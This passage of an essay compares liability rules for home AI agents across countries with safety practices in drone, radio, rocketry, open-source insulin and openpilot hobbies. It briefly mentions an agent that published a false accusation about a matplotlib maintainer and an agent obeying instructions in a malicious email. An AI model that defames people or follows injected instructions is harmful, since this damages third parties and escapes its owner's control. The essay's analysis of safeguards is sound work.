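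In March, The Star's *China's OpenClaw frenzy tests Xi's approach to regulate AI* (2026) reported that no Chinese regulation settled who was responsible for an agent's actions. The Supreme People's Court partly answered this on 7 September, in guidance for judges. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* explains that the person claiming compensation generally has to prove that the defendant was at fault. Judges should consider how autonomous the system was, what risks it posed, what the parties did to prevent harm, and how well they could foresee and control it. The AI bears no responsibility. The guidance doesn't create new law, but Chinese courts take such documents seriously.

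Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports that the same court had already published cases in February in which drivers remained fully responsible for safe driving after switching on assisted driving. Those were criminal cases about road safety, so they don't bind anyone who leaves a pump running. But they suggest that a Chinese judge would be unlikely to excuse an owner who blamed the agent.

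### A flooded neighbour

Suppose an agent waters tomatoes in a third-floor flat. One night it runs the pump for half an hour, and 30 litres of water leak through the ceiling of the flat below.

The neighbour's most obvious claim is against the owner, for negligence. In most English-speaking countries, the neighbour has to show that the owner owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and caused damage as a result. The dispute would mostly be about what reasonable care required. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. If the chance of a flood is 2% a year and a flood would cost $5,000, the expected loss is $100 a year. An owner who didn't fit a $15 float switch would have difficulty defending that decision. (The figures are illustrative,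 and courts rarely do the sum so literally.)

The difference between advisory and enforced limits therefore matters legally. An owner who only wrote "never flood the floor" in a prompt would have to explain why that was enough, when the framework's documentation calls such text "soft guidance only". An owner who used a five-litre tank would have a good answer, because the tank limits how much water can spill.

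Home builders are unlikely to escape liability by blaming the model. When a Canadian passenger sued Air Canada over wrong advice from its chatbot, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024. The case concerned a company and a customer, but the reasoning would apply at least as easily to a home builder whose model controls a pump.

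Some countries make the neighbour's case easier. French law can hold people liable for damage caused by things in their keeping, even if nobody proves carelessness. English law has a strict rule for dangerous things that escape from someone's land, but judges have been reluctant to apply it to household water. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), a stranger blocked an upstairs sink and left the tap running, and the water ruined a tenant's stock below. The building's owner was not liable. An agent that followed instructions in a stranger's malicious email would raise a similar problem, although an owner would now struggle to argue that prompt injection was unforeseeable.

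The neighbour could also bring a claim against the manufacturers. If the pump's relay stuck because of a defect, its maker could be liable under the new European directive, and the owner's failure to add a backup wouldn't reduce what the maker owed the neighbour. A claim against the company behind the model would be harder. The neighbour would have to show that the model lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, though a judge can presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The company would reply that it never supplied a pump controller. Anthropic would have a weaker case for saying this than most companies, because it advertised Sol and the directive requires courts to consider "reasonably foreseeable use".

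### A defamed stranger

The same agent might also have a blog and publish a false accusation about somebody, much as the matplotlib maintainer says an agent did to him. The new European directive would not help the victim, because it covers injury, property and personal data but not reputation. The victim would have to rely on defamation law, which was designed for people who know what they are publishing.

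In the United States, a private person generally has to show that the defendant was at least negligent in publishing a false statement. If the owner never read the post, the dispute will be over whether it was careless to give an agent a public blog and leave it alone. The victim has a much stronger case if the agent had written something similar before. The owner might also invoke Section 230, the American law that protects internet users from liability for material that someone else provides. It is unsettled whether a model's output counts as someone else's material when the owner set up the agent, wrote its personality and switched it on.

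The best-known American ruling on a model's false statements is a poor guide for home builders. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a claim by Mark Walters, a radio host, after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against him. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings about errors and on the fact that the one journalist who saw the accusation didn't believe it. Those reasons may not apply to a public blog post without a warning.

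European data protection law gives victims another way to seek redress. It exempts purely personal and household activity, but in 2003 the EU's highest court refused to apply that exemption to Bodil Lindqvist, a church volunteer in Sweden who had put details about her colleagues on a home-made website. The court's reason was that anyone on the internet could read the site. By the same logic, if an agent researches a stranger and publishes a profile, its owner could face demands for correction, deletion and compensation.

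Notice and intention matter in Chinese law. Under guidance from the Supreme People's Court, AI companies can be liable if they fail to act after someone tells them about infringing content, according to Newsgd's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes*. A user who deliberately prompts a model to produce harmful content can also be liable. An owner who meant no harm and read nothing would probably be judged under the general rules on fault.

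| Who | Flooded neighbour | Defamed stranger |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Repair costs if careless, and in France possibly even if not | Damages or a correction, if leaving the agent unread was careless |
| The maker of a faulty pump or relay | Compensation under the new EU rules, for parts first supplied after 8 December 2026 | Nothing |
| OpenClaw's foundation | Probably nothing under the EU rules, though the limits of the open-source exclusion are disputed | Probably nothing, but few cases exist |
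| The model company | Possible in theory, with a defect or fault hard to prove | Unsettled, and more likely after a complaint it ignored |
| The site hosting the post | Nothing | Little in the United States; removal after notice in the EU |

Someone with a good legal claim may still be unable to collect damages. The victim of an anonymous agent has to find its owner, which may mean going to court to get a name from the website. The owner may be a student with a Raspberry Pi and no money to pay. Home insurance often covers water damage to a neighbour, but many American policies cover defamation only as an optional extra. It is also unclear how many hobbyists know they could be liable, and the threat of liability can't influence people who are unaware of it.

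### Drones, radios and rockets

Learning to fly model aircraft used to be hard, so beginners joined clubs. Clubs had a field, experienced members who taught newcomers, and insurance that covered harm to other people. In the United States, the Academy of Model Aeronautics organised much of this for decades, and the government mostly stayed out of it.

Drones that hover by themselves broke the arrangement, because a person could buy one in a shop, fly it in the park that afternoon, and never meet a club member. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring hobbyists to register in December 2015. A court struck down the requirement in 2017, and Congress restored it later that year. Recreational pilots now have to register drones over 250 grams, keep them in sight, get permission to fly near many airports, and pass a free online test. The test lets people correct wrong answers until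 they pass, so it informs them without keeping anyone out. Most registered drones must also broadcast an identifying signal.

DJI, the largest manufacturer, also stopped its drones from taking off in restricted areas. In January 2025 it changed its software to replace most of those blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. That same month, a pilot lost sight of a small drone over Los Angeles, and it hit a firefighting aircraft, putting the aircraft out of service for several days.

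The FAA reports more than 100 drone sightings near airports each month. Some are probably mistakes, and a sighting isn't a collision. Without knowing how many flights people make, nobody can tell from this number whether the rules have made flying safer.

Amateur radio operators must pass a licence exam before they may transmit. In the United States, someone who fails can usually try again with different questions, but can't correct wrong answers, as people can on the drone test. Operators must also give their call sign every ten minutes during a conversation. These rules work partly because interference is easy to notice, and other amateurs can often locate the source. Volunteers monitor the bands and report persistent offenders to the government.

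American amateur radio rules are unusually relevant because they also cover unattended machines. Only certain kinds of station may run with nobody at the controls, and they must stop if the authorities report that they are transmitting improperly. A station operated by remote control must have equipment that limits transmission to three minutes if the control link fails. A timeout on a robot's motors works on the same principle. Good outcome data on amateur radio are hard to find, since the usual harm is interference and nobody publishes its rate per operator.

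Rocketry became safer when factory-made motors spared hobbyists the most dangerous job, making the fuel. In the 1950s, teenagers mixed their own, and some were badly hurt. In the United States, the two national clubs now certify adults at three levels, and reputable dealers sell larger, high-power motors only to people with the right certificate. To get the first certificate, a member has to build a rocket, fly it in front of a witness and recover it in good condition. The second also requires a written exam.

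Flights usually take place at a club's field, with permission to use the airspace, minimum distances for spectators, and a safety officer who can refuse a launch. Club insurance gives members another reason to follow the rules. The clubs' system doesn't depend entirely on government control of the fuel, since certification continued after a federal court in 2009 overturned the classification of the usual propellant as an explosive. The National Association of Rocketry claims an excellent record over hundreds of millions of model launches, but that is the hobby's own estimate, and the rockets were mostly small.

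### Insulin and driving

Two other hobbies are much closer to home agents, because their members also put software in charge of something that can hurt people.

People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin, and too much can kill them within hours. Around 2014, some of them got tired of waiting for companies to sell a system that adjusted the dose automatically. They connected a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a small computer or phone, and shared the code. The best-known projects are OpenAPS, which Dana Lewis, Scott Leibrand and others released in 2015, and Loop, which runs on an iPhone. A controlled part mattered here as it did in rocketry, but in the opposite way, because early builders needed particular old pumps whose security flaw let outside software control them.

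OpenAPS is designed on the assumption that its calculations will sometimes be wrong. The user sets a maximum rate of insulin delivery and a maximum amount of extra insulin in the body, and the code won't exceed either. It changes the dose by sending the pump a temporary rate that expires, typically after 30 minutes. If the computer crashes or the radio link drops, the temporary rate runs out and the pump returns to the ordinary rate that the user and their doctor had programmed.

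A related Android program, AndroidAPS, unlocks its features in stages. New users have to answer questions about how it works and spend time approving its suggestions by hand before it will deliver insulin automatically. Its early automatic stage can reduce insulin but not add more. Skipping these stages requires changing the code, which makes them harder to ignore than a warning in a manual.

Open-source insulin delivery projects have the best outcome data of any of the hobbies. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside et al., 2022) randomly assigned 97 children and adults in New Zealand to use either an open-source system or an ordinary pump with a sensor. After 24 weeks, the open-source group's glucose was in the target range for over three hours more per day (14 percentage points) than the other group's. Nobody in either group had a dangerous low that required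 another person's help. The trial was supervised and used a modern pump, so it is strong evidence for the software but weaker evidence about people who set it up alone.

Lum and colleagues (2021) followed 558 new Loop users at home for six months. Reported episodes of severe low blood sugar fell from 181 per 100 people per year in the three months before the study to 18.7 during it. The whole drop can't be attributed to the software, because there was no comparison group and people may have started using Loop after an unusually bad few months. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration warned against unauthorised systems after one gave a patient too much insulin. In 2023 it cleared a commercial version of Loop.

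Openpilot is driver-assistance software that steers, accelerates and brakes some ordinary cars while the driver watches the road. George Hotz's company, comma, planned to sell it in a finished device. In October 2016 the US road safety regulator asked for details about the device's safety, and Hotz cancelled the product. About a month later he published the software for free. The company now sells a device on which owners install openpilot themselves.

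The project's safety rules require that the driver can always take over at once by pressing the brake or a cancel button, and that the car does not change course too fast for the driver to react. Separate safety code blocks commands that would steer or brake too hard, whatever the driving model outputs. A camera checks whether the driver is paying attention.

Because the code is open source, anyone can publish a version with the checks removed. Comma bans versions from its servers, along with their users, if they weaken driver monitoring or the limits on steering and braking. It also restricts the use of the openpilot name and requires versions that change the safety code to pass the project's full set of safety tests. People can ignore these rules if they don't need comma's servers, but most presumably find it easier to comply.

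In a 2020 test of design and performance, Consumer Reports rated comma's device above 16 systems from car manufacturers, partly because it monitored drivers well. The company reports a very large number of miles driven, but mileage can't show that openpilot is safer without an independent crash rate for similar cars and drivers.

### What home agents can borrow

An agent needs no airspace, radio spectrum, launch field or special motor. Its parts are a computer, a model and some free software, all of which have other uses. A beginner can therefore build one without passing most of the points where someone in an older hobby could have stopped them and asked questions.

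| Older control | Nearest equivalent for a home agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Call sign and licence for radio | An account that names the person behind the agent | Most accounts are free and easy to replace |
| Certificate needed to buy a large rocket motor | An account with a model company | Owners can download an open-weight model |
| Club field with a safety officer | A forum or a skill store's review | Agents run in private, where nobody can refuse a launch |
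| Limits in shared insulin or driving code | Caps in firmware and a hold on outgoing messages | Owners can remove them, and some harms have no simple cap |

Almost everything the insulin projects could do wrong involved a dose that was too high or too low, so a few numeric limits could rule out most of the worst outcomes. A tomato pump is similar, and a home builder can copy the approach almost exactly, including a watering command that expires. An agent with an email account is a different problem, because a numeric limit can't separate a polite message from a libelous one. For accounts, the closest equivalent to a dose limit is to hold anything addressed to outsiders until a person has read it.

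The risk also falls on different people. Someone who builds an insulin system has a powerful reason to read the instructions and test carefully, because a mistake will hurt them or their child first. The operator of an agent that writes about strangers may suffer nothing from its mistakes. Openpilot is in between, since a crash could hurt the driver and anyone else on the road.

Clubs had influence over beginners because beginners needed help, and the history of drones suggests that this influence can end quickly. A new OpenClaw user who gets stuck can ask the agent, which will often fix the problem without giving the warning an experienced club member would have given. OpenClaw 2.0 made this easier by having the agent handle much of its own setup. But that change also makes possible a safeguard that model aircraft never had. The setup conversation could grant permissions in stages, as AndroidAPS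 does. The agent would begin by only reading and drafting, and gain the power to send, delete or run a pump after the owner had watched it for a while. If code enforced these stages, they would be more effective than a forum post, and they wouldn't need a regulator.

### Sellers, tinkerers and the careless

The argument for regulating sellers and platforms is mostly practical. They are far fewer than hobbyists and easier to find, and they choose settings that most customers will never change. For example, many of the exposed OpenClaw installations that Censys found appeared to be on Alibaba's servers, so a safer template from that one company could have protected thousands of owners who had never read a security guide. China's March guidelines asked cloud providers for security assessments and stronger basic protections. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National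 Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) describes a later voluntary pact in which the country's large technology companies promised better safeguards for agents but also committed to spreading agents through industry.

Platform rules can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen withdrew user-created agents in July 2026, shortly before Chinese rules on humanlike AI took effect. The rules were meant partly to protect children. The companies evidently found it easier to remove every user's agent than to make them all comply. Someone who had built a companion on their own computer, with their own framework, wouldn't have lost it that way.

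Critics of regulation can cite openpilot, since a letter from the authorities ended a product with an identifiable seller and led to free code that anyone could alter. Supporters can answer that the company still sells the hardware and runs the servers, which is why it can enforce limits on other people's versions. The outcome looks reasonably good, but it depended on the company caring about its safety code, which a regulator can't count on.

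Rules for individual builders would probably work worse. If owners had to register every agent, the tissue-culture grower who published a detailed log would most likely do so, but an anonymous operator who wanted to see what happened would not. Enforcement would require inspecting people's homes or internet traffic, which seems disproportionate when an agent is only tending a potted basil plant. If the rules applied to the software instead, much of the burden would fall on volunteers, and OpenClaw's maintainers were already struggling to keep up with security reports. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu (2026) argues that non-commercial, fully open-source AI should be exempt from liability, but accepts that open release may increase misuse.

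That exemption makes more sense for people who write and share code than for people who run it. A volunteer who publishes code for a pump controller can't see that someone's pump sits above a ceiling, but the pump's owner can. Ordinary negligence law already divides responsibility roughly this way, and it adds little burden for careful hobbyists, who have usually taken the precautions a court would look for. But victims can use it only after the damage is done, and only against people they can find.

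Whether rules can reach careless owners depends largely on where they get their agents, which nobody has measured. If they mostly buy a ready-made device or rent a hosted agent, rules for sellers will reach them. If they download free software and a free model, there is no seller to regulate, and the best place to intervene may be the service through which the agent affects other people. A code-hosting site or an email provider could require automated accounts to identify themselves and name a contact who can switch the agent off, much as a call sign identifies a radio operator. China's May document proposes exploring a registry of agents with digital identities and information about their developers. A public registry could expose hobbyists who have good reasons to stay anonymous. A site could reduce that risk by keeping the contact's name private and forwarding complaints, but this works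 only if the contact reads them.
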